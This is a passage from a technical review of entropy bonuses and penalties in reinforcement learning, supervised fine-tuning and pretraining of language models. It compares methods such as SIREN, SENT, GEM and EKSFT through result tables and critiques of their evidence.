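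| AEnt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 45.0 | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| AEnt | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 61.6 | 62.5 | 64.4 |
| AEnt | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 51.4 | 51.5 | 54.2 |
| TRE-P | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, MATH | 57.0 | 56.6 | 58.3 |
| TRE-P | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, Countdown | 64.1 | 63.2 | 67.0 |
| TRE-P | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, MATH | 73.5 | 73.7 | 74.3 |
| TRE-P | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Countdown | 72.4 | 72.6 | 75.3 |

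The selective bonus has the highest score in every row, beating training without a bonus by 0.7 to 2.9 points. The consistency across three groups is the best evidence that a selective bonus helps. AEnt also matched ordinary GRPO's best score in less computing time, taking 35 GPU hours instead of 57 on the first 1.5-billion-parameter model and 186 instead of 237 on the second. It took longer to reach its own best score, 69 and 275 hours.

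TRE has the most reliable measurements, because each of its test sets has 5,000 problems and the researchers sampled eight answers to each. The closest competing method was KL-Cov, from Cui and colleagues, which limits updates on a few tokens and has no entropy bonus. On the smaller model, KL-Cov scored 58.2% on MATH and 66.5% on Countdown, both within half a point of TRE-P. On the larger model, TRE-P led by 0.5 points on MATH and 1.9 on Countdown.

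Huang and colleagues also varied the size of the token set on the smaller model. Accuracy on Countdown was 66.3% with two tokens and 65.0% with ten. With the total-probability rule, it was 67.0% at P = 0.99 and 65.7% at P = 0.999, which includes more low-probability tokens. These comparisons are the clearest evidence for restricting the tokens, because nothing else in the method changes. The effect is small, at 1.3 points in both cases. The researchers ran this search on the same test problems they used for the main results, which favours the chosen settings, but those settings also gave gains on the larger model without a new search.

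### Majority voting and single answers

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, SIREN beat a plain entropy bonus by 5.4 points in majority-vote accuracy but by 1.6 points in single-answer accuracy. To measure majority-vote accuracy, Jiang and colleagues sample 8 or 32 answers to each problem and check whether the most common final answer is right. Majority-vote accuracy was 54.6% with SIREN, 49.2% with the plain bonus and 48.7% with no bonus.

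Majority-vote accuracy and single-answer accuracy can differ because a majority vote depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Suppose a model gets a problem right in 12 of 32 attempts. The vote fails if all 20 wrong attempts give the same number but succeeds if they scatter over many numbers. Single-answer accuracy is 37.5% in both cases. SIREN's gain was larger by majority vote than for single answers, so a user who asks for one answer gets the smaller benefit. The difference suggests that the correct answer became the most common one on more problems, partly because the wrong answers agreed with each other less.

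The majority-vote lead also depends on very few problems. By majority vote, SIREN solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and the plain bonus solved 10. On the 2025 set the counts were 8 and 6. Because all five benchmarks count equally in the average, these five extra problems account for 3.3 points of SIREN's 5.4-point average lead. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the lead was 0.8 points.

SIREN's results on other measures of variety are mixed. Its advantage in pass@k grew with k on the easier benchmarks, and it had the best pass@256 on AIME 2025. On AIME 2024, its pass@256 was slightly lower than that of some baselines.

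### Which part of SIREN produces the gain?

Jiang and colleagues removed SIREN's parts one at a time, and also tested the squared distance alone. All of these runs used Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

| Version | Majority vote | Single answer |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.7 | 44.2 |
| Plain bonus | 49.2 | 44.5 |
| Squared distance only | 52.3 | 43.6 |
| Squared distance and top-p mask | 48.9 | 44.0 |
| Squared distance and peak-entropy mask | 49.2 | 43.1 |
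| Both masks, ordinary bonus | 44.3 | 30.6 |
| All three | 54.6 | 46.1 |

Using the squared distance without selecting tokens or positions gives 3.1 of the 5.4 points by which SIREN beats the plain bonus in majority voting. For single answers, it scores slightly below training with no bonus, and only the full method brings an improvement.

Using both masks without the squared distance gave the worst result. Entropy rose far too high even with β = 0.0001, a tenth of the value at which a plain bonus was harmless. This counts against the explanation that entropy explodes because the vocabulary is large and answers are long, since the masks are supposed to deal with both. The leak into the tail described above may be part of the cause. The peak-entropy mask may also contribute, because it concentrates the bonus on positions that are already uncertain and selects them again after each update.

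The middle rows are also hard to explain, because adding either mask alone to the squared distance lowers majority-vote accuracy by about three points, while adding both raises it by 2.3 points. The masks could interact in this way, but random variation between training runs is at least as plausible an explanation, and the table gives only one score per version. If runs vary by two or three points, we can't tell from the ablation how much each mask contributes.

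### Protecting confident positions instead

SENT, the method of Cao and colleagues, takes the opposite view of which positions need help. It leaves high-entropy positions alone and keeps low-entropy ones from becoming even more certain. It does this with a KL penalty towards a reference model, so it contains no entropy bonus. The weight of the penalty at each position is

- 0 for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy
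- 0.5 for the other 80%
- 2 for a tiny fraction of that 80% (the default setting is 0.0002) where a high log-probability coincides with a high advantage

According to Cui and colleagues' covariance analysis, the tokens in the last group cause most of the loss of entropy. SENT also reorders the training data. Before training, the model answers each problem eight times, and the researchers compute the semantic entropy of its final answers. Training starts with the half of the problems whose answers agree most.

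The table shows accuracy for single answers, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The first column of results also averages over sets of 8, 16 and 32 samples, while the other columns use only sets of 16.

| Training | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 34.9 | 38.7 | 61.5 |
| Plain entropy bonus | 40.8 | 39.6 | |
| High-entropy tokens only | 43.0 | 38.8 | |
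| SENT | 44.0 | 42.2 | 66.5 |

Pass@16 also rose, from 60.7% to 68.5% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 75.6% to 81.4% on the largest. For Qwen3-14B, the published scores on two benchmarks, AMC23 and MATH500, are identical, at 100% for pass@16 and 93.75% for single answers. One pair may be a copying error, which would make the 14-billion-parameter averages unreliable.

The baseline for the smallest model is weak, because ordinary GRPO lowered its score from the 37.8% it had before any training. The likely cause is the limit of 2,048 tokens per answer during training. This model often writes longer answers than that, and an answer cut off before its conclusion counts as wrong, so training favors shorter answers. After GRPO, its answers on the six tests averaged 2,530 tokens, compared with 4,113 after SENT. The researchers interpret the extra length as deeper reasoning. A simpler explanation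 is that the KL penalty kept the model close to its original behavior, which the length limit would otherwise have damaged.

The ablation fits this second explanation. On the same model, ordinary GRPO scored 35.4% with 16 samples per problem. Reordering the data, with no change to the loss, raised this to 42.1%. The token-level penalty without the reordering gave 43.3%, and the two together gave 43.8%, 1.7 points more than reordering alone. Since two unrelated changes produced similar gains of 6.7 and 7.9 points, most of the gain probably comes from avoiding a fault in the baseline.

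Cao and colleagues also tested a reward for high-entropy positions, an idea similar to SIREN's peak-entropy mask. This reward scored 39.9%, compared with 40.8% for the plain bonus. That is evidence against selecting positions by high entropy alone, although the test had no target level to limit the reward.

### How much of the gain would survive?

AEnt's results depend on AIME much as SIREN's do. On both 1.5-billion-parameter models, it beat the plain bonus by five points on AIME 2024. Shen sampled four answers to each of the 30 problems, so five points is six more correct answers out of 120. Those six answers account for about half of AEnt's lead in the six-benchmark average. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the lead is broader, with gains of 3.7 points on the harder MATH problems and 5.6 on OlympiadBench.

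Choosing checkpoints by their test accuracy can also enlarge a method's lead. Jiang and colleagues tested every 10 steps of a 714-step run, which gave each method about 70 chances to score well by luck. Methods whose scores fluctuate more benefit more from these chances.

Research groups' results for the same method can differ by more than the gains being measured. Clip-Cov, another method by Cui and colleagues, limits updates on the tokens most responsible for lowering entropy. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Jiang and colleagues found that training with Clip-Cov scored 1.2 points lower than training without it, while Hao and colleagues, who averaged two training runs, found that it scored 1.5 points higher. The two groups used different training data and slightly different benchmarks. The 2.7-point difference between their results is larger than SIREN's gain for single answers over training with no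 bonus, which is 1.9 points.

The selective methods also have more settings than a plain bonus. TRE adds only the size of its token set. SIREN adds a probability threshold and an entropy quantile, and takes its target from the model. AEnt has eight settings: the dropped fraction, the two ends of the entropy band, two limits on the coefficient, the coefficient's starting value, the step size κ and the epoch at which adjustment begins. Shen used different values in each of three set-ups, so a new user would probably have to tune them again. Shen tried only one coefficient for the plain bonus on the first model, 0.002. Huang and colleagues tested the plain bonus more fairly, with three coefficients.

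These tests cover a narrow range of models. All are Qwen models or build on one, except Llama-3.1-8B, which answered fewer than 9% of the problems correctly even with SIREN. The largest model, tested in SENT, has 14 billion parameters.

### Independent tests and code

None of the four methods' developers compared their method with any of the other three. Outside groups have tested the ideas behind the methods more than the methods themselves. In experiments by Hu and colleagues, restricting a bonus to the most likely tokens removed its harm but was barely better than using no bonus, and retraining with Skywork's adjustable coefficient helped on two of three models.

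*HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) compared several forms of entropy regularisation when few training problems are available. A plain bonus often made entropy explode and produced poor scores. Other methods held entropy at moderate levels but still scored well below HEAL, the paper's own method. HEAL makes entropy follow the pattern it shows in training on a broader range of problems. The paper concludes that how entropy changes over time matters more than its level, which challenges any method with a fixed entropy target. The comparison has the same weakness as the others, since HEAL's developers ran the baselines.

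There is less evidence on code, because SIREN, AEnt and TRE were not tested on programming tasks. Cao and colleagues tested the smallest model, which they had trained only on mathematics, on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. With 16 samples, SENT scored 24.2% for single answers and 48.1% for pass@16, while ordinary GRPO scored 22.6% and 44.2%. The GRPO baseline is the same weakened model as before, so part of SENT's lead may again come from the limit on answer length.

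*EARL* (2025) trained a model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips, and applied the reinforcement-learning update only to tokens above an entropy cut-off. Its developers concluded that applying the update to a minority of high-entropy tokens worked best, but scores did not improve steadily as the cut-off rose. Excluding the 20% of tokens with the lowest entropy lowered pass@1 from 72.7% to 70.5% on one set of problems and from 48.8% to 47.3% on another, but raised the share of designs that worked correctly on a third test from 62.0% to 72.4%.

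*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) reports the most recent result on code, which concerns the level of entropy. Its method trains a model without a trusted verifier, rewarding programs according to how well their behaviour agrees with that of other sampled programs. The paper compares entropy ceilings of 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0 nats on Qwen3-8B with LiveCodeBench, tracking pass@1 and pass@16 during training. Higher entropy did not necessarily give a higher pass@k. Extra variety can also make an agreement-based reward less reliable, so the result may not carry over fully to training with unit tests.

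## Does keeping the distribution wide help supervised fine-tuning?

Developers often run supervised fine-tuning on example answers before reinforcement learning with a verifier, so that enough of the model's samples pass the verifier for reinforcement learning to work. But if fine-tuning also narrows the range of answers the model produces, reinforcement learning has fewer different answers to compare. Several teams have therefore changed the fine-tuning loss to leave more probability on tokens other than those in the examples.

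Keeping the distribution wide during supervised fine-tuning has usually raised accuracy over many samples, but it has raised single-answer accuracy in some experiments and lowered it in others. Accuracy after later reinforcement learning rose by one to three points in two studies of new fine-tuning losses, although a related pretraining experiment suggests the opposite effect.

### Why one example answer narrows the model

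Fine-tuning data usually contain one example answer per prompt, so only one next token follows each prefix. Cross-entropy is lowest only when the model gives that token probability 1, which makes the entropy of its next-token distribution zero.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, describe each training step as moving logits from all the other tokens to the example token. If the example sentence is "I like coffee", the step also lowers the logit of "tea". This continues while any other token has probability left. Pretraining uses the same loss, but on so much text that similar prefixes continue in many ways, which balances these transfers. A few thousand example answers don't provide that balance.

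Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, confirmed across several model families that outputs become less varied after fine-tuning. They attribute this to the model fitting the dominant patterns in a small dataset while neglecting the rare ones, and to it forgetting alternatives it learned in pretraining.

Supervised fine-tuning may improve a model's single answers but reduce the number of problems it solves over many samples. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy-KL Divergence-based Token Masking*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on worked mathematics solutions and tested it on AIME 2025. Plain cross-entropy raised pass@1 from 22.4% to 27.8% and pass@32 from 53.3% to 56.7%. Beyond about 140 samples per problem, however, the untuned model solved more problems than the tuned one.

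An untuned model can easily overtake a tuned one as the number of samples grows. Suppose the untuned model solves every problem in 2% of its attempts, while the tuned model solves 60% of the problems in half its attempts and never solves the rest. The tuned model's pass@1 is 30%, compared with 2% for the untuned model, but the untuned model has the higher pass@N once N exceeds about 45. *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (2025), by Feng Chen and colleagues, reports the same conflict in cross-entropy training, which can lower pass@N while pass@1 is still rising.

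### Losses that ease off as the model becomes confident

Their remedy is to train for pass@N directly. If the model gives the whole example answer a probability p, the chance that N samples include it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, and the loss is minus the logarithm of that chance. Its gradient is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

N p (1 − p)ᴺ⁻¹ / (1 − (1 − p)ᴺ)

For N = 8, this factor is 0.97 at p = 0.01, 0.30 at p = 0.25 and 0.03 at p = 0.5. Once eight attempts are very likely to include the example, training barely raises its probability further.

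GEM, which Li and colleagues first released in 2024, works on single tokens. Its stated goal is to minimize

KL(π‖d) − γH

where d is the distribution of next tokens in the data and γ is the weight of an entropy bonus. Cross-entropy corresponds to the KL divergence in the opposite direction, KL(d‖π). The best π is proportional to d raised to the power 1/(1 + γ). In the main experiments this power is 0.7. If 70% of the examples continue with one token and 30% with another, GEM's best probability for the common token is 0.64, the same as for cross-entropy with a bonus of β = 0.5.

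Nobody can compute this objective directly, because the data provide samples from d but not its probabilities. GEM instead divides the model's logits by 0.7 to get a sharper distribution, then uses that distribution's probabilities in place of the model's to set how far each logit moves. Unlikely tokens have even less probability in the sharper distribution, so training lowers their logits less than cross-entropy would.

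Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM's gradient is that of cross-entropy applied to the sharpened distribution. If the data contain only one continuation, GEM, like cross-entropy, is minimized by giving it probability 1, which sharpening leaves unchanged. If there are several, the ideal GEM model equals the ideal cross-entropy model sampled at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.43, so matching it requires no new loss. Klypa and Cherednichenko point out that real fine-tuning stops before reaching either minimum, so the two losses still produce different models.

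*SED-SFT* (Chen, Liu and Meng, 2026) adds a simpler term, (p − ½)², where p is the probability of the example token. The term pulls p towards 0.5, where a choice between two options is most uncertain, but it is not the Shannon entropy. The table compares the net upward push on the example token's logit, in units of the learning rate, when there is only one alternative token.

| Loss | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
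|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.50 | 0.100 | 0.0100 |
| GEM | 0.50 | 0.042 | 0.0014 |
| Cross-entropy with the squared term | 0.50 | 0.028 | 0.0003 |
| Cross-entropy with an entropy bonus, β = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.001 | −0.0127 |

Only the ordinary entropy bonus reverses the push towards certainty, at a probability of about 0.90. GEM and the squared term weaken the push, so the model still becomes more certain, but more slowly. The variety they preserve therefore depends on how long training lasts.

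### Choosing the positions and the rivals

As in reinforcement learning, most positions in an example answer have only one sensible token. SED-SFT therefore adds the probabilities of the two most likely tokens at each position and applies the squared term only where this sum is lowest, which is 30% of positions in the main setting. Cross-entropy still applies at every position.

Liu and colleagues go further with EKSFT. They remove the example token from the loss at the positions with the highest entropy and at those where the model has moved furthest from the untuned model, as measured by KL divergence. The two groups overlap by about half. At these positions the loss contains only an entropy bonus and a KL penalty for diverging from the untuned model. They argue that imitating one author's choice at an uncertain point teaches the model to memorize, while the remaining tokens are enough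 to bring out abilities it already has.

Wang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LP-SFT*, protect the alternative tokens themselves. They measured the effective number of options among the 30 most likely tokens and found that it clusters near whole numbers. At many positions, a model splits its probability almost evenly among two, three or more tokens. Another cluster, at ten, comes mostly from the digits 0 to 9 in dates, identifiers and web addresses. Variety in these digits is worth little because a different random digit does not change the reasoning.

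The method takes the untuned model's ten most likely tokens, removes the example token, and rescales the rest to add up to 1. A KL term then penalizes changes to the proportions among these alternatives. For example, if the untuned model gives the example token 0.5 and three alternatives 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the KL term only penalizes changes to the alternatives' 6:3:1 ratio, so the example token is free to gain probability. If the example token stayed in the set, its probability could not settle above 0.75 with equal weights on the supervised loss and the KL term.

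The term is zero whenever the alternatives to the target token keep the proportions they had in the untuned model, whether they share half of the probability or a thousandth of it. It therefore preserves their ranking but not their chance of being sampled, although Wang and colleagues say it keeps them from vanishing. Any gain in variety must be indirect, probably because holding the proportions fixed across thousands of positions keeps the shared weights closer to the untuned model.

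### One answer and many samples

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on general instructions with cross-entropy and with GEM. Average token-level entropy was 0.42 nats with cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM, equivalent to 1.5 and 2.1 equally likely options per token. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, single answers were correct about equally often, 32.7% of the time with cross-entropy and 32.6% with GEM. With 100 samples per task, at least one answer was correct on 75.5% of tasks with cross-entropy and 82.5% with GEM, a difference of about 11 tasks out of 163.

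A user who samples 100 programs also needs a way to find the correct one. Unit tests do this for code, but in conversation a second model is needed to choose the best response. When a reward model, which scores answers for quality, selected the best of 32 responses, GEM's win rate against GPT-4 was 3.1 points higher than cross-entropy's, compared with 0.4 points higher for single responses. GEM also reduced forgetting. After fine-tuning, the average score on six general tests fell by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 points with cross-entropy.

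Wang and colleagues compared several losses for fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on a mixed-domain training set. The table shows averages over two mathematics and two coding benchmarks, with 10 to 32 samples per problem in the last column. Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) multiplies each token's loss by the model's probability for that token, which strengthens choices the model already favors.

| Training | One answer | Many samples |
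|---|---|---|
| None | 56.0 | 74.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 42.9 | 69.4 |
| GEM | 40.5 | 69.2 |
| DFT | 44.4 | 53.8 |
| LP-SFT | 53.7 | 73.2 |

LP-SFT did much better than cross-entropy on both measures, and Wang and colleagues report that the gains persist on a 72-billion-parameter model. But the untuned Qwen3-14B has the highest averages, so training on the example answers made the model worse at these tasks. A method that resists change therefore had an advantage regardless of its effect on entropy. DFT shows most clearly why the two columns should be reported separately, because it beat cross-entropy by 1.5 points on single answers but scored almost 16 points lower over many samples.

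Liu and colleagues tested the entropy bonus more directly by removing parts of EKSFT. Training on 3,000 example solutions improved both of their models. The table shows averages over four competition mathematics benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 | Qwen3-4B, pass@32 | Qwen3-8B, pass@1 | Qwen3-8B, pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 41.0 | 63.3 | 39.1 | 70.4 |
| Positions removed, no other term | 39.4 | 62.5 | 41.3 | 67.0 |
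| Positions removed, entropy bonus | 38.6 | 65.0 | 40.2 | 66.7 |
| Positions removed, KL penalty | 39.6 | 60.9 | 40.8 | 64.5 |
| Complete EKSFT | 41.7 | 68.4 | 43.1 | 71.8 |

Adding the bonus to a loss that already has the KL penalty raises pass@32 by more than seven points on both models, and pass@1 by about two. Without the KL penalty, the bonus lowers pass@1 on both models and raises pass@32 only on the smaller one. This may be because the KL penalty strongly discourages putting probability on tokens that were very unlikely under the untuned model, so the bonus can spread probability only among sensible alternatives.

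Three of the four benchmarks appear to have only 30 problems each, so these figures are noisy. On Qwen3-8B at pass@32, the complete method solves only one more problem than cross-entropy in total across the four benchmarks.

None of these results shows that higher entropy generally improves single answers. GEM scored below cross-entropy in Wang and colleagues' tests. It also scored lower on mathematics in Chen and colleagues' tests, by 2.4 points on one model and 1.7 on the other. Dhanakshirur and colleagues raised single-answer accuracy by penalizing entropy instead.

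### Accuracy after later reinforcement learning

Two of the teams then trained each fine-tuned model further with reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on eight mathematics benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models on four. The table gives single-answer accuracy before and after reinforcement learning, averaged over these benchmarks.

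| Fine-tuning loss | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 22.3 → 35.7 | 43.3 → 56.0 | 41.0 → 45.8 | 39.1 → 48.3 |
| GEM | 20.6 → 32.7 | 40.9 → 55.5 | | |
| DFT | 25.4 → 31.0 | 54.2 → 55.4 | 35.5 → 39.1 | 36.2 → 39.9 |
| SED-SFT | 22.0 → 37.7 | 42.3 → 57.2 | | |
| EKSFT | | | 41.7 → 47.4 | 43.1 → 51.1 |

After reinforcement learning, SED-SFT scored 2.06 points above cross-entropy on the Llama model and 1.20 points above it on the Qwen model. Before reinforcement learning, it was behind by 0.2 and 1.0 points respectively, so its whole advantage appeared during that stage. EKSFT's final lead was 1.6 points on the smaller Qwen3 model and 2.8 on the larger. Its lead at pass@32 also grew during reinforcement learning, to more than five points on each model.

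DFT is the best evidence that starting reinforcement learning from a narrow distribution is harmful. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the DFT model was 11 points ahead of the cross-entropy model after fine-tuning, but it gained almost nothing from reinforcement learning and finished last, as it did on the other three models. On both Qwen3 models, reinforcement learning gave better results when it started from the untuned model (43.4% and 46.6%) than from the DFT model.

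Starting from a wider distribution does not reliably help, however. Chen and colleagues used Self-BLEU to measure how much the wording of the Llama model's answers overlapped, with lower scores meaning more varied text. The scores were 51 for DFT, 43 for cross-entropy, 39 for GEM and 36 for SED-SFT. GEM produced more varied answers than cross-entropy but had lower final scores on both models. Chen and colleagues attribute this to GEM encouraging diversity at every position, including those where only one token is right. The Llama results support this explanation, since removing the selection of positions from SED-SFT lowered its final score from 37.7% to 35.1%, below cross-entropy. On the Qwen model, however, the version without selection scored 56.6%, still above cross-entropy.

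SED-SFT's gain also depends on how many positions it selects. On the Llama model, applying the term at 20% or 50% of positions instead of 30% gave a score of 35.7%, the same as cross-entropy. Chen and colleagues ran this search on the benchmarks they use for the main result, so some of the 2.06-point gain may come from picking the best setting. AMC23 and a set of Chinese college-entrance problems account for more than half of the gain.

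Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity or Precision?*, asked the same question one stage earlier, by changing the pretraining loss. They treat next-token prediction as reinforcement learning in which the correct token earns a reward of 1/π and every other token earns nothing, which is equivalent to cross-entropy. They then change the reward for the correct token to

(1/π)^((1 − π)^b)

The objective is cross-entropy when b = 0. At π = 0.5, setting b = −0.25 strengthens the push by 14% and leads to lower entropy, while b = 0.5 weakens it by 18% and leads to higher entropy. Separate runs changed the rewards for wrong tokens. One version gave 0.1 to wrong tokens among the 100 most likely, which protects likely alternatives. Another gave −0.1 to every token outside the top 100, which suppresses unlikely tokens.

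Wu and colleagues trained models from scratch on 600 billion tokens and then ran 1,000 steps of GRPO. The table shows the models' single-answer accuracy after GRPO, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks. The two larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their parameters for each token.

| Pretraining loss | 4 billion parameters | 10 billion | 20 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
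| Cross-entropy | 20.5 | 14.4 | 34.8 |
| Lower entropy (b = −0.25) | 21.3 | 16.2 | 36.1 |
| Higher entropy (b = 0.5) | 21.4 | 14.5 | 32.4 |
| Tail suppressed | 21.3 | 16.5 | 36.0 |

On the smallest model, the variants scored the same. On the two larger models, the variants that started with lower entropy scored 1.7 and 3.7 points higher than those that started with higher entropy. The higher-entropy variants also lost their diversity early in reinforcement learning, when their entropy collapsed and their answers became much shorter. A wide starting distribution therefore does not guarantee exploration later.

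These results need not contradict those for SED-SFT and EKSFT. Suppressing the tail of unlikely tokens worked as well as lowering entropy overall, and it leaves the likely alternatives alone. EKSFT also adds entropy while using a KL penalty to hold the tail down. Spreading probability among a few plausible tokens seems to help later reinforcement learning, but a fatter tail can produce the same entropy. The comparison is indirect, though, because Wu and colleagues changed the model's training from the start, while the fine-tuning methods briefly adjust a model that is already trained.

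### Style and variety in ordinary text

Variety can be useful in itself for stories and advice, whereas a mathematics problem has one correct result. Klypa and Cherednichenko's tests include story continuation and prompts that call for several distinct answers. Their loss, TOFU, combines GEM with a weight that emphasizes tokens the model finds unlikely. With the weight's exponent set to 1, a token with probability 0.1 counts almost six times as much as one with probability 0.9. The weight is meant to help the model learn rare patterns in the data, while GEM's softer push is meant to limit forgetting. They report that TOFU produces more varied outputs than existing losses while preserving response quality.

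*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (Mahapatra, 2026) compares how often 24 stylistic features, such as bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into", appear in the output of 13 models and in a large sample of human text. On average, "in conclusion" appeared about 50 times as often in the models' output as in the human text, and semicolons appeared 3% as often. Part of the gap must come from the prompts, which all ask for expository essays, while the human sample covers every kind of document.

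Mahapatra then trained a 410-million-parameter language model from scratch with four strengths of entropy bonus. In the table, a style ratio of 1 means the features are on average as frequent as in human text. The last column is the share of four-word sequences that do not repeat.

| β | Style ratio | Perplexity | Distinct four-word sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 48 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 0.96 | 54 | 0.41 |
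| 1 | 2.16 | 239 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 787 | 0.80 |

Mahapatra's results support the weakest bonus (β = 0.1) better than the strongest (β = 5), which Mahapatra recommends for combining a fairly natural style with the greatest variety. At β = 0.1, the style ratio is closest to 1 and perplexity hardly rises. At β = 5, perplexity is 16 times the baseline, which suggests that much of the added variety is text that makes little sense, since random words also rarely repeat. The style ratio is a rough guide because it averages over features, so overuse of one can cancel underuse of another.

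The study also compares four pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions. Mahapatra found no statistically significant difference in style and concluded that fine-tuning does not cause the "AI voice". But the average ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs and fell slightly in the other. With so few pairs and such variable features, the test could easily miss a real effect.

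## When does an entropy penalty make supervised fine-tuning more accurate?

Most of the fine-tuning losses in the previous section are designed to keep probability on alternatives to the example answer. Dhanakshirur and colleagues do the reverse by adding an entropy penalty, λH, to the cross-entropy loss. On two mathematics benchmarks and one programming benchmark, their best settings beat plain cross-entropy by four to nine points. They give a theoretical reason to expect a gain, but the theory fits language models poorly. The untuned models also seem to score well above every fine-tuned one, so the penalty may mostly undo harm that fine-tuning caused.

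### One example, many correct answers

Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the answer in the training data, even when a verifier would accept other answers. If a problem has two correct answers and one wrong one, and the training data contain only the first, a model that assigns them probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 has the same loss as a model that assigns 0.6, 0 and 0.4. However, the first model is never wrong, while the second is wrong 40% of the time. Dhanakshirur and colleagues call this probability of a wrong answer the verifier risk.

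Entropy doesn't distinguish these two models either, since both have 0.67 nats. The argument for the penalty is less direct. The example answer is known to be correct, so moving probability onto it can't lower accuracy. The penalty also removes correct alternatives, but that doesn't hurt a user who samples only one answer.

Cross-entropy alone would eventually do the same on the training questions. The difficulty is with new questions, where the model has to generalize.

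### A counterexample

Dhanakshirur and colleagues construct a set of models in which a bad model has the lowest cross-entropy. Every question has three possible answers. One model, u, always gives them probabilities 1/2, 1/2 and 0. On each question, every other model gives 5/8 to one of the first two answers, 1/8 to the other and 1/4 to the third. The set contains a model for every possible combination, across questions, of which answer gets 5/8.

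Suppose u generates the training examples, so the first two answers are correct and the third is wrong. If no question appears twice, some rival model assigns the highest probability to the example answer on every training question.

| Model | Cross-entropy on the examples | H (nats) | Chance of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| u, the true model | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| The rival that matches the examples | 0.470 | 0.900 | 25% |

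Cross-entropy selects the rival, and more data does not necessarily prevent this. For any number of examples m, the proof uses a pool of about m²/2 questions. With 1,000 examples and 499,500 questions, the chance that no question repeats is about 37%.

With an entropy penalty of weight λ, the loss is 0.693 + 0.693λ for u and 0.470 + 0.900λ for the alternative. The two are equal at λ ≈ 1.08, and u has the lower loss above that value.

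The rival has a lower training loss because it memorizes the training examples. On new questions, its most likely answer matches the example answer only half the time, so its average loss is 1.27, compared with 0.693 for u. A developer who checked the loss on held-out examples would therefore reject the rival even without an entropy penalty.

### The theorem

The positive result concerns PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". A method PAC-learns a class of models if, given enough examples, it very probably selects one whose error rate is close to the best in the class. Dhanakshirur and colleagues proved this for the method that minimizes

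−ln p(y) + λ S_α(p)

where p is the model's distribution over whole answers and y is the example answer. S_α is the family of measures that runs from support size at α = 0 to the effective number of options at α = 1. The proof requires λ to grow without limit, and α to shrink to zero, as the number of examples increases.

It also needs assumptions about the class:

- The author of the examples is a member of the class and never gives a wrong answer.
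- The class has finitely many support patterns, where a pattern lists the answers with nonzero probability for every question. The counterexample has infinitely many models but only two patterns.
- Every nonzero probability is at least some fixed number η. In the counterexample η is 1/8.

The proof starts from support size. A model's chance of a wrong answer is at most the number of extra answers it allows, meaning answers that the author of the examples never gives. For any question,

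extra answers = missing answers + (model's support size − author's support size)

where the missing answers are those the author gives and the model rules out. The author gives each of its answers with probability at least η, so a model with missing answers soon meets an example to which it assigns probability zero, and its loss becomes infinite. Among the models that survive, the one with the smallest support has no extra answers. Since there are only finitely many patterns, a large enough sample gives a reliable estimate for all of them at once.

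The remaining steps make the loss differentiable. Letting λ grow ensures that small differences in cross-entropy can't outweigh a difference in support. Replacing the support size with S_α causes an error of at most (1 − η^(α/(1−α)))/η, which goes to zero as α approaches zero.

The paper also gives a sufficient number of examples, which for the counterexample's values is about 980,000 for an error of at most 10% with 95% confidence. Bounds of this kind are usually very loose, and this one is mainly useful for showing that the number grows in proportion to 1/η².

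### From the theorem to the training loss

The loss in the experiments differs from the one in the theorem in several ways.

| | Theorem | Experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution | Over whole answers | Over the next token, at positions in the example answer |
| Order α | Shrinks towards 0 | 1 in the main runs |
| Weight λ | Grows with the data | Fixed, between 0.3 and 8 |
| Penalized quantity | S_α | Its logarithm, H |

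The change of order is risky at high λ, because Shannon entropy can be low when the support is large. Suppose u is again the true model, and its only rival gives probability 0.05 to each of the two correct answers and 0.9 to the wrong one. The rival's entropy is only 0.39 nats, so for λ above about 7.7 it has a lower penalized loss than u. A penalty on support size would always be lower for u, because u allows two answers and the rival allows three. S_α ranks the two models correctly at α = 0.25, where the rival scores 2.39 and u scores 2, but not at α = 0.5, where the rival scores 1.95 and u still scores 2.

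A deeper problem is that the softmax conflicts with the assumption that whoever wrote the examples is never wrong. Dhanakshirur and colleagues argue that a minimum probability η is natural for language models because the softmax never gives an exact zero. But then every member of the class, including the writer of the examples, would sometimes give a wrong answer. Treating tiny probabilities as zeros would avoid the contradiction informally. The researchers also note that 1/η is astronomically large for a language model, so the guarantee would apply only with far more data than anyone has.

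The theorem is therefore a reason to try a penalty on spread, but it can't predict how well a particular λ will work on a real model.

### What demonstrations can't teach

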